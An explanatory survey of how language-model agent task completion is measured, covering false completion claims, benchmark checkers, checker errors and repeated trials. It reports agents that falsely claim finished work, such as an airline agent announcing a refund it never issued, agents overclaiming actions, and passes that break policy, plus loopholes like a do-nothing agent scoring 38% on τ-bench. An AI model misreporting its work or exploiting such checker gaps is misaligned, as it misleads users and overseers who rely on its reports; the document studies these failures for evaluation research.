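# Measuring whether language-model agents complete their tasks: benchmarks, false-completion detection and repeated trials

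## What it means for an agent to complete a task

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in several steps through tools such as a command line, a browser or a database interface. Agents answer customers, repair software and operate websites, often without a person watching each step. Measuring whether they complete their tasks is hard because they often report that a task is done when it is not, and an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next identical attempt. Evaluators therefore have to check the result instead of relying on the agent's report, and run each task more than once.

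### What a run leaves behind

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and sent a $686 refund to the customer's card, but the database has no record of this.

The airline is simulated. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first version as part of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them. That version consists of a database with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, thirteen tools that read or change the database, and a written policy on bookings, cancellations and refunds. A second language model plays the customer. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the reservation, checks the request against the policy and, if a refund is due, calls a tool that writes it to the database. In Advani's example, no refund was recorded in the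 database, but the agent closed the conversation as though one had been.

The *harness* is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools, passes on their results and controls when the attempt ends. A *run* is one attempt at one task, from a set starting state until the harness ends it (papers also say trial, episode or attempt). Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness can visibly affect the results. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model Claude Opus 5 controlled a simulated two-armed robot on 25 tasks, with three runs of each. It solved 19 tasks at least once under the benchmark's own harness and 14 under Anthropic's Claude Code, though the share of successful runs differed by only four percentage points.

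When a run stops, it leaves three things. The *end state* is the condition of the files, database or application, which in this example is a database with no refund in it. The *completion claim* is the agent's statement that the task is done. The *trajectory* is the record of every message, tool call and tool result in the run.

Whether an agent has completed a task depends mainly on the end state. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes completion as reaching a desired state or meeting the criteria set for the task. Usually the agent must also leave everything else unchanged. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to mark all five unread invoice emails as read. The agent fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and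 an unrelated message. The end state is not always enough to judge completion. In four of the 25 robot tasks, success depends on whether some event happened during the run, and the τ-bench checker also looks for certain facts in the agent's messages to the customer, such as the amount a return would save.

A completion claim may be a sentence or an entry in a status field, and either can be hard to interpret. Advani sorted the closing messages of 1,730 failed customer-service runs using one set of text patterns for success claims and another for admissions of failure, and 361 messages matched both sets or neither. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated personal apps, agents write "success" or "fail" into a database. But two of the four agent designs in Advani's data wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome, so their status field carries no information. Browser agents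 end a run with a "finished" action, which, as Yin and colleagues note, they can take without asserting that the task succeeded.

The trajectory contains the agent's claim and whatever the tools returned about the end state, but not the end state itself. The tool output is often, but not always, enough to judge whether the task was completed. Yin and colleagues built websites that show a "Saved" message although nothing has reached the server. A trajectory from such a site looks like a success unless the agent reread the data. Even without such a trap, a reader of the trajectory sees less than a program that can query the application. *OpenComputer* (2026), a suite of tasks in desktop software, compared a program that read the application's exact state with a language model working as judge on 120 completed runs. The program agreed with human annotators on 113 runs, and the language model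 agreed on 95.

Methods for checking task completion differ in which of these they examine. Benchmark checkers and regression tests examine the end state. Detectors and LLM judges (language models that decide whether a run succeeded) use the trajectory, sometimes along with the finished product. Completion gates, which must pass before the harness accepts a claim, usually examine the state while the agent can still change it. The claim alone doesn't establish whether the agent completed the task, but evaluators need to record it to measure false claims.

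### The claim set against the check

A *checker* is whatever decides whether a run succeeded. Setting its verdict against the agent's claim gives four outcomes.

| | Checker passes the run | Checker fails the run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent says the task is done | True completion | False completion |
| Agent says it did not finish | Success reported as failure | Honest failure |

The refund is a false completion because the agent reported a refund it had not issued. If the agent had said that it could not issue the refund and passed the customer to a human, the run would have been an honest failure. The airline's database would have been equally wrong, but the customer would have known to keep asking.

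Lyu and colleagues found that agents rarely reported a success as a failure. This happened in 2 of 126 successful runs across three pairings of model and harness, two with Claude Opus 5 and one with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. More often, a step or time limit cut the agent off before it could report anything, so the run fit neither row of the table. This happened in 12 of Opus 5's 75 runs under the benchmark's own harness, and one of those 12 had succeeded.

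Some agents fail mainly by not reporting that they have finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) placed agents in simulated houses, required each to end with a report, and scored the state of the house and the report separately. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. Doubao both reached the goal and reported correctly in 37.1% of episodes, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL, which typically failed by continuing past the goal until it ran out of steps.

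Papers use the word "overclaim" for different things. Lyu and colleagues use it for false completion. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) instead check the agent's final message against the trajectory. An agent overclaims if it says that it read a file it never opened, even if the review it delivers is correct. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) look at every checkable statement in an agent's report on its work. They observe that a report can be inaccurate when the task is finished and accurate when it is not. These last two papers measure whether the agent tells the truth about its work, which only partly overlaps with false completion.

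### Three rates of false completion

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and the checker passes 76 of them. The agent claims completion in 72 of those and wrongly reports failure in the other 4. In the 24 runs that the checker fails, the agent claims completion in 18 and correctly reports failure in 6. The 18 false completions could reasonably be divided by any of three totals to give a rate.

- Divided by the 24 failed runs, the rate is 75%. This tells a developer how the agent behaves when it fails.
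- Divided by the 90 completion claims, it is 20%. A user who has just read "done" wants this number.
- Divided by all 100 runs, it is 18%. An operator can multiply it by the volume of work to estimate how many unnoticed failures will pile up.

All three denominators are in use. Advani divides by failed runs. Yin and colleagues report, among other figures, the share of runs declared finished that had failed. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026), which studies agents that write code for mechanical parts, divides by all runs. It also reports claim precision, the share of completion claims that are true.

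Their results show that the numerator matters as well. Agents that wrote the code in a single attempt claimed completion in 98% of runs, with a claim precision of 64%, so about 35% of all runs carried a false claim. The paper's "silent-failure rate" for the same runs is only 14.1% because a silent failure must produce a valid solid that looks like a part. The rate therefore leaves out false claims about code that produced no valid solid.

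Runs in which the agent makes no claim cause a similar problem, because the false-claim rate depends on whether they are counted. In Lyu and colleagues' tests with the benchmark's own harness, Opus 5 made false claims in 13 of 38 failed runs, or 34%. Excluding the 11 failed runs in which it made no claim raises the rate to 13 of 27, or 48%. Advani excludes such runs from the AppWorld count.

Which of two agents has the higher false-completion rate can depend on the denominator. *CURA* (2026), a paper on alarms for agents that operate a computer, gives counts for two agents on the same 361 tasks. The stronger agent, built on qwen3.7-plus, solved 290 tasks and claimed completion 331 times, 64 of them falsely. The weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113 and claimed completion 214 times, 118 of them falsely. As a share of completion claims, the stronger agent's false-completion rate is lower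 (19% against 55%), but as a share of failed tasks it is higher (90% against 48%).

| False completions as a share of | Invented agent | Opus 5 on robot tasks | qwen3.7-plus agent | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| failed runs | 18/24 = 75% | 13/38 = 34% | 64/71 = 90% | 118/248 = 48% |
| completion claims | 18/90 = 20% | 13/49 = 27% | 64/331 = 19% | 118/214 = 55% |
| all runs | 18/100 = 18% | 13/75 = 17% | 64/361 = 18% | 118/361 = 33% |

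Judged by its claims, the stronger agent is much the safer of the two. Judged by its failures, it is much the worse: it never once declared that it had failed, while the weaker agent did so 142 times. (The weaker agent was not always right to. It had only 130 failed runs without a success claim, so at least 12 of those admissions came on tasks it had in fact solved.)

The reversal happens because the rate over failed runs depends only on what an agent does when it fails, while the other two also depend on how often it fails. An agent that solves 99 tasks in 100 and reports success every time has a false-completion rate of 1% over its claims and 100% over its failed runs. As agents get better at their tasks, the rates over claims and over all runs can therefore fall even if the agents are no more likely to report their failures. This is partly why it is hard to give one figure for how common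 false completion is across real agents.

### Repeated deterministic checking

*Repeated deterministic checking* means running a task many times from the same starting state and judging every end state with the same deterministic checker, a program that always gives the same verdict on the same end state. For the refund, an evaluator would restore the database before each run, let the agent handle the request, and use a program to compare the result with the correct records. This produces a count, such as 41 passes in 50 runs, while a single run would produce only one pass or fail.

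Evaluators repeat the run because the agent, unlike the checker, is not deterministic. Mohammadi and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software testing, which deals with programs that behave the same way each time. In τ-bench, the database tools are fixed code, but the harness samples both the agent's and the simulated customer's messages from language models, so the same request can go differently on every run.

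Repeated runs of the same task can end differently even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. *AgentRewind* (2026) ran 82 software-engineering tasks at this setting with two models and four ways of handling a rejected submission, repeating each of the 656 combinations three times. All three runs ended with the same verdict in 490 combinations (74.7%). The checkers were plain Python programs that made no random choices, and only one, which waits for a local service to start, could give a different verdict because of timing. Nearly all of the disagreement must therefore have come from differences in the agent's path, the tools' output or the timing of the file system. Agreement was lowest, at 48.8%, when one of the two models was used with a strategy that added a monitoring model to block individual actions.

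A deterministic checker can still be wrong, and it will then be wrong in the same way on every run, so repeating the trials will not average out the error.

Most work on measuring completion follows from these distinctions. A benchmark has to specify the correct end state and compare the agent's with it, and its checker may reject good work or pass bad work. With a sound checker, researchers can count how often agents report unfinished work as done. Outside a benchmark, there is often no specified end state, so detectors and judges look for signs of failure in the trajectory, and gates test the work before the agent stops. Repeated runs show how consistent an agent is, and more precise estimates require more runs. Regression tests compare repeated runs of two versions of an agent to check whether a change of model, prompt, tools or harness has made it worse.

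## How agent benchmarks check the end state

Benchmarks specify the correct end state in different ways. For a software repair they usually use a set of tests, and for a customer-service request they use the database as it should be afterwards. Researchers introduced most of these designs in 2023 and 2024, and the 2026 versions of the benchmarks apply them to harder tasks.

### Hidden software tests

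In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix a real fault in a real program. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks from GitHub, where programmers store code, report problems ("issues") and propose changes ("pull requests"). They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the developers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests on the code before and after each change and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

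The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and produces a patch, which is a file of line changes. The checker applies the patch to a fresh copy of the code, adds the tests that the developers wrote for their own fix, and runs them. The agent has not seen these tests. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), a patch passes only if every test that the developers' fix turned from failing to passing now passes, and every test that passed before still passes. The first group checks whether the patch repaired the fault, and the second, a median of 51 tests per task, checks whether it broke anything else in the program.

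The checker cannot detect faults in behaviour that the tests don't cover. In 60% of the tasks, a single test checks whether the agent fixed the problem, so a patch that handles only the tested case can pass.

In 2023, the best-performing model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, describes later benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which has more reliable tasks, and SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder ones.

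Terminal-Bench, which launched in May 2025 with 80 tasks, extends hidden tests from code repair to almost any command-line task, including compiling code, training models and configuring systems. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated, reproducible software environment), a test suite, and a reference solution showing one valid approach.

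In early designs of this kind, the tests could run in the same environment where the agent had worked. In Terminal-Bench 3.0, the harness instead copies the agent's outputs, such as a database snapshot, a trained model or a formal proof, into a second container at the end of a run and tests them there. This blocks many ways for an agent to pass without doing the work. However, the tests check only what the harness copies, so they would miss harm that the agent did elsewhere in its own container.

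Keeping the outputs also lets the maintainers correct a faulty test and regrade old runs without repeating them. From Terminal-Bench 4.0 onwards, a new first digit in the version number means that evaluators must rerun the agents because the tasks or their environments have changed. If only the second digit changes, they just need to regrade the saved outputs. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that the newest models from every developer had solved in all five attempts.

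Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 83.8% of runs on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, where the best score was 34.4%. Newer models do better on version 4.0, but the result depends heavily on the harness. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 63 of version 4.0's 66 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 60.3% of them in a minimal harness called PI and 49.2% in OpenHands, while Claude Opus 5 passed 30.2% in PI and 57.1% in OpenHands.

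### A τ-bench task from start to reward

τ-bench compares the final database with a target. One of its tasks, which Yao and colleagues give in full, takes place in a simulated shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The order in question includes a blue steel water bottle that cost $54.04. The agent has fifteen tools, seven of which change the database, and a written policy. The policy allows a customer to return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, and requires the customer's confirmation first.

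The model that plays the customer follows instructions that the agent cannot see. The customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return the bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest version of each. If only one of these is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. Davis is also in debt and sad, and gives very brief replies.

The customer model opens with a request. The agent has to identify the customer, find the order and apply the policy, which permits only one of the two changes. It should look up the prices and tell the customer, Davis, that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. After Davis chooses the return and confirms it, the agent should call the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and the right credit card. The run ends when the customer model sends a stop signal.

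The checker then does two things. It compares the whole database with the one that a single correct return would leave, and it searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The reward is

r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the databases are identical and r_output is 1 if both strings appear. Either is otherwise 0, so an agent that makes the correct return but mentions only one amount scores 0. The order in which it looks things up and the wording of its messages don't matter.

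Because the check compares the whole database, a run also fails if the agent causes a side effect, such as cancelling another customer's order. This means each task must have exactly one correct outcome. If the instructions did not specify how Davis wanted to receive the refund, for example, the customer model's answer might vary between runs, and an agent that correctly followed it would sometimes fail. To find such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and inspected every task with a low or zero success rate.

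The check misses anything that affects neither the database nor the two strings. An agent that returns the bottle without asking for confirmation breaks the policy but still earns the reward, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that swaps the amounts and tells Davis the exchange would save $54.04 also earns the reward, because the checker searches only for the digits.

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. *τ³-Bench* (Sierra, 2026) reports that the best text agents had reached about 85% by 2026. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, also added a harder banking domain in which the agent must search 698 internal documents for the right procedure. The checker still checks for the correct database updates, such as a frozen card or an opened dispute. The best model at release succeeded on about 25% of these tasks, and on only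 40% when Sierra gave it the documents it needed. Sierra later estimated the remaining room for improvement at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score near 37%.

Checking the database also works regardless of how the agent communicates. Sierra's *τ-voice* uses the same tasks and evaluator for spoken conversations, and the best agent had reached 67% on it by April 2026.

### Assertions, and customers who can act

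A checker can test a list of assertions, each a condition that the end state must meet, instead of comparing the end state with one complete target. Different end states can then pass.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses assertions to check the end state in a telecom domain with "dual control", where both the customer and the agent can act on the environment. In the original τ-bench, the customer could only talk. Here, the customer model has a simulated phone with 30 tools, half for reading its state and half for changing it, while the agent has 13 tools for the company's records. If the phone is in airplane mode, the agent cannot turn that mode off itself, so it has to work out the cause from what the customer reports and explain what to do. Other faults need action on both sides, such as enabling roaming on the account and turning on mobile data on the phone.

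Barres and colleagues generated the tasks from small components, each with three kinds of function. An initialization function creates a fault, for example by turning on airplane mode. A solution function repairs it. An assertion function tests the result, for example by checking whether the phone has service. Combining components gave 2,285 tasks, from which they chose 114. A program confirmed that, for every combination, the assertions held only after all the solution functions had run, so each task starts out unsolved and has at least one known solution.

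These assertions are less strict than τ-bench's full comparison. If the agent restores service but also makes an unnecessary change to the customer's account, the run still passes because the phone has service, unless another assertion covers that change.

Dual control makes the tasks harder. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of them under dual control and 18 percentage points more when it controlled the phone itself. For o4-mini, the difference was 25 points.

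In all three domains, the customer model can also make mistakes that prevent the agent from completing the task. Human annotators found such mistakes in 13 of 100 airline conversations, 6 of 50 shop conversations and 3 of 50 telecom conversations. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone, whose tools and state constrain what the customer model can do. A checker that reads only the end state correctly detects that the database is wrong after such a run, but it counts the run as the agent's failure even though the agent was not at fault.

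AppWorld also uses assertions. *ProST* (2025) describes it as a benchmark of 750 tasks in simplified versions of nine applications, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. The agent writes code that calls the applications' interfaces, about 50 lines for a typical task. The checker then tests the final database against several handwritten assertions.

Such assertions can check for side effects as well as goals. If the task is to repay a friend, one assertion can require the payment and another can require that the agent paid nobody else. Unlike τ-bench's comparison, these assertions detect only the unwanted changes that someone thought to rule out.

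### Matching a final answer

Some tasks change nothing, so a benchmark checks the agent's answer instead of a database. *GAIA* (2023) is a benchmark of research questions that an agent can answer by browsing the web, reading files and calculating. One question is how many thousand hours Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record marathon pace. Each question has a single correct answer, which is a few words, a number or a short list. The checker puts the agent's answer into a standard format and tests whether it matches the correct one.

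Comparing the agent's final answer with a reference answer is the easiest check to build, and it uses the least evidence. It cannot distinguish a guess from a properly researched answer. It also gives a score of zero both to an agent that states a wrong answer and to one that admits it could not find the answer.

GAIA's starting state isn't fixed either. Agents retrieve live web pages, so runs of the same question can differ (*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, 2025). If a page changes between two runs, a difference in results may come from the page rather than the agent. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compared 14 models on 165 GAIA questions, the best agent answered 64.8% correctly.

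### Scripts that inspect applications

Desktop work leaves its results in many places, including spreadsheets, browser settings and mail folders. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) therefore has a separate evaluation script for each of its 369 tasks, drawing on 134 evaluation functions.

The harness starts each run by restoring a virtual machine (a simulated computer) to an exact saved state, called a snapshot. It then loads the task's files and opens the applications, and the agent works with mouse and keyboard. After the agent stops, the harness may save files or reopen applications so that the script can read the results. The script then retrieves and tests the relevant data, such as the browser's cookie data when the task was to delete Amazon's cookies. When the correct answer changes over time, as with a researcher's citation count, the script fetches the current value and compares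 the agent's result with it.

A benchmark's harness can hide an agent's error when it prepares the evidence for checking. For example, if the harness saves a spreadsheet before the script checks it, the script cannot detect whether the agent had saved it, even though a user would have lost any unsaved work.

A script can also check too little. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. A script that checked only the places along the route would accept driving directions. To find such gaps, the benchmark's developers had other people complete the tasks, asked coding agents to write adversarial tests, and read through the runs of several strong agents.

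Its 108 tasks take a person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. The checker tests an average of 27 conditions per task. Programs test most of them, but a language model judges the rest, such as whether an edited image looks right or an email suits its context, so the checker is not fully deterministic. The model's judgements make up 11.5% of the total score and at most half the score for any one task.

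The best agent in 2024 completed 12.2% of OSWorld's tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. With partial credit, it averaged 54.8% on OSWorld 2.0, so it often did much of the work but left some of it wrong or unfinished.

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to 300 tasks on Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. The researchers built 18 applications for it, including a bank, a shop and a travel agency, so that they could control all the data and the date. The applications log completed actions such as transfers and bookings, and the evaluator reads this log along with the final records. It can therefore catch an action that the agent performed twice. In one run, an agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. In another, an agent made five travel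 bookings but duplicated one and left out another, an error that a script that only counted bookings would have missed.

OS-Omni's evaluators return one of four results: pass, fail, undetermined or error. Most other checkers return only pass or fail, so a crashed virtual machine or a bug in the evaluation script can look like a failure by the agent. Shen and colleagues recommend reporting such invalid runs separately. Benchmarks without separate categories for these runs need another rule for scoring them. Li and colleagues, for example, reran tasks after infrastructure failures and scored a task zero if the last run still produced no valid result.

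Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest average across platforms at 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people who had not seen the tasks before. Results differ widely between platforms. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 95.8% of the Linux tasks but only 18.8% of the iOS tasks.

### Completion claims and repeated runs

All of these benchmarks except SWE-bench receive something from the agent that could serve as a completion claim. The claim rarely affects the score.

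| Benchmark | How the agent signals that it has finished | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | It submits a patch, with no statement | None |
| Terminal-Bench | A closing message, if the harness produces one | None |
| τ-bench, τ²-bench | Messages to the customer | None, apart from any facts the task requires |
| AppWorld | "Success" or "fail" in a status field | The database assertions decide |
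| GAIA | The answer itself | The answer is all that the checker reads |
| OSWorld | A DONE or FAIL action | FAIL earns credit if the task is impossible |
| OS-Omni | A DONE or FAIL action, with a message on some platforms | The final state decides |

OSWorld comes closest to scoring honesty, because it gives an agent credit for correctly declaring a task infeasible. On a feasible task, though, an agent that gives up and says so gets the same zero as one that falsely reports success. τ²-bench also gives both a zero, so Advani had to use the agents' closing messages to tell the two cases apart.

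Benchmarks more commonly repeat tasks than score an agent's claim to have completed them. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, and Barres and colleagues ran every task four times. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, leaderboard scores are generally averages over several repetitions of the whole task set. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* page adds a margin for variation between runs. Models are not always run the same number of times. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 data include 370 runs by GPT-5.6 Terra, five for each of the 74 tasks, but only 265 by Claude Fable 5.

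In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a collection of tasks in the style of SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 60 tasks in each programming language three times. In Python it passed 36.1% of runs and solved 36.7% of tasks at least once, so it almost always solved the same tasks again. In Go it passed 15% of runs but solved 25% of tasks at least once, so it often failed on tasks it had solved in another run. One run per task would have estimated the pass rate in each language but would not have shown this difference in consistency.

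OS-Omni's published results come from one run per task. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 20 of the benchmark's 48 iOS tasks (41.7%). That score doesn't show how many of the 28 failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task done, even though the harness records that action, or whether the agent would solve the same 20 tasks again. An evaluator can answer both questions by running each task several times with a deterministic check and storing the agent's claim alongside the verdict on every run.

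## When the check itself is wrong

Even a deterministic checker can be wrong. It can pass a run in which the agent did not complete the task (a *false pass*) or fail a run in which the agent did complete it (a *false fail*).

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of a false fail. The task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name. The task description doesn't mention the function, so a working patch that uses any other name fails.

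False passes come from tests that check too little. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports on a Northwestern University study of 112 real security bugs. For a bug in the programming language PHP, one patch corrects the faulty logic. Another makes PHP return an error whenever an input looks unusual, which stops the crash but breaks calls that PHP should handle. Both patches pass PHP's existing tests, and only the test the maintainers wrote for their own fix distinguishes them. Across the study, the newest Claude model stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time.

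*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers, defines the false-pass rate as the share of incorrect results that pass and the false-fail rate as the share of correct results that fail. If the maintainers' tests are right, about 39 patches in 100 are wrong, and about 29 of those 39 stop the crash. A benchmark that checks only whether the crash stops would then have a false-pass rate of roughly 74%.

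The review also distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the result. A deterministic checker's errors are systematic. For example, the tests above fail every patch that lacks `get_annotation`, no matter how many such patches the agent writes.

### The agent that does nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 17 widely used benchmarks and drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist is based on two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark targets. *Outcome validity* means that a positive verdict indicates that the agent solved the task.

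Their best-known case comes from τ-bench. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, work out that it cannot make the change, and refuse, so the correct end state is an unchanged database. An agent that returns only empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks and scores 38%. A GPT-4o agent that tried to serve the customers scored 35%.

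The database comparison works correctly here, but the end state is the same whether the agent refused properly or did nothing. The empty agent therefore passes these tasks even though it cannot read a ticket rule, so they do not meet the first condition. A few other tasks in the benchmark check only for certain text in the agent's messages, so an agent that recites the whole database to the customer passes them.

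Zhu and colleagues then applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. Some flaws raised scores and others lowered them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its random test inputs varied in value but never in shape. OSWorld understated one agent's score on browser tasks by 28 points because 13 of the 46 tasks had stopped working when live websites changed.

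### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to get rid of bad tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures.

It took 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

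- In 49 problems (35.5%), narrow tests insisted on details of the implementation, as with `get_annotation`.
- In 26 (18.8%), wide tests checked for behaviour that the description did not request. In one of these, the developers' change had fixed three separate issues. The task describes one of them, and the tests cover all three.
- The other 7 (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited sample, which OpenAI chose because models often failed those problems, and a faulty test is one possible cause of failure. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* nevertheless reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. The audit supports only the claim that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, have serious faults. It provides little evidence about the other 362. If a model consistently solves a problem, the test must accept some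 solutions, but it may also accept wrong ones.

Some models passed even the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description does not mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, so the tests partly measured memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

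OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, coding agents investigated each task inside its own software environment and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

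The faults fell into four main categories: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, misleading prompts and low-coverage tests. The first two correspond to the narrow and wide tests of the first audit. Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages describe the whole public benchmark. They may be too low, since neither review included the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared. The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents chose in 4.1%.

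The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587. The agents' review left only 531 sound tasks. At least 56 of those passes must therefore have been on broken tasks, either because the tests were too weak or because the model supplied a detail that the prompt left out.

### Audits of failed runs

Most audits examine runs that a benchmark scored as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 such runs from five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 runs the agent had completed the task but the checker rejected the result. In the other 7 the task was impossible, for example because a website required visitors to prove they were human. The error rate varied with the type of check. WebArena, which matches text, web addresses and page contents, wrongly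 rejected 5 of 23 runs. In WorkArena, where programs inspect records and fields in a business application, the reviewers found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. With so few runs per benchmark, these differences are only suggestive.

Dong and colleagues point out that their sample cannot reveal false passes. The same bias can arise while developers are building a benchmark, because they are more likely to notice a surprising failure than a surprising success. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 defects that its developers found in their own checks, of which 24 caused false fails and 2 caused false passes. The developers had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

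Repairing faulty checks and rerunning the agents directly measures how much the faults affected scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 to make version 2.1, and ran 19 agents on both versions. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, mainly because the repaired tests accepted solutions that the old ones had rejected. Some other repairs made tests stricter and lowered the pass rate. Agents' scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and their ranks by up to three places, although the overall order stayed much the same.

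Timeouts are a borderline case, because whether they count as false fails depends on whether speed was part of the task. More than half of the failed runs on version 2.1 timed out. When Buchanan and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 up to 32 times as long, a gap of about 20 points between two harnesses mostly disappeared.

### Correct end states, broken procedures

The designers of τ-bench acknowledged that an agent could break the written policy and still earn the reward. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often this happens. They ran three models on the shop and airline tasks, four times each, and then had GPT-5 read every transcript alongside the policy. A run kept its pass only if the agent met six further conditions:

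- its actions followed the policy
- it described the policy correctly
- it did what it said it had done
- it reported data accurately
- it respected the customer's stated wishes
- it answered the customer's questions.

They call a passing run that breaks any of these a *corrupt success*. Between 27% and 78% of passing runs were corrupt, depending on the model and domain.

| Original score → score with the six conditions | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
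|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, share of runs passed | 79% → 58% | 61% → 27% | 68% → 16% |
| Shop, pass^4 | 58% → 24% | 31% → 4% | 46% → 3% |
| Airline, share of runs passed | 60% → 44% | 48% → 30% | 40% → 9% |
| Airline, pass^4 | 44% → 18% | 28% → 6% | 18% → 2% |

The conditions also change the ranking. Mistral beats Kimi in the shop on the original score and loses to it on the stricter one.

Whether these are false passes depends on what counts as the task. If following the policy is part of the job, a refund that the policy forbids is clearly a false pass. But the six conditions treat every violation alike, so an agent that makes a permitted refund but misstates a rule loses its pass too. The figures also depend on GPT-5's judgement. The researchers checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. They checked only runs that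 GPT-5 had flagged, so they did not measure how many violations it missed, including in its own runs.

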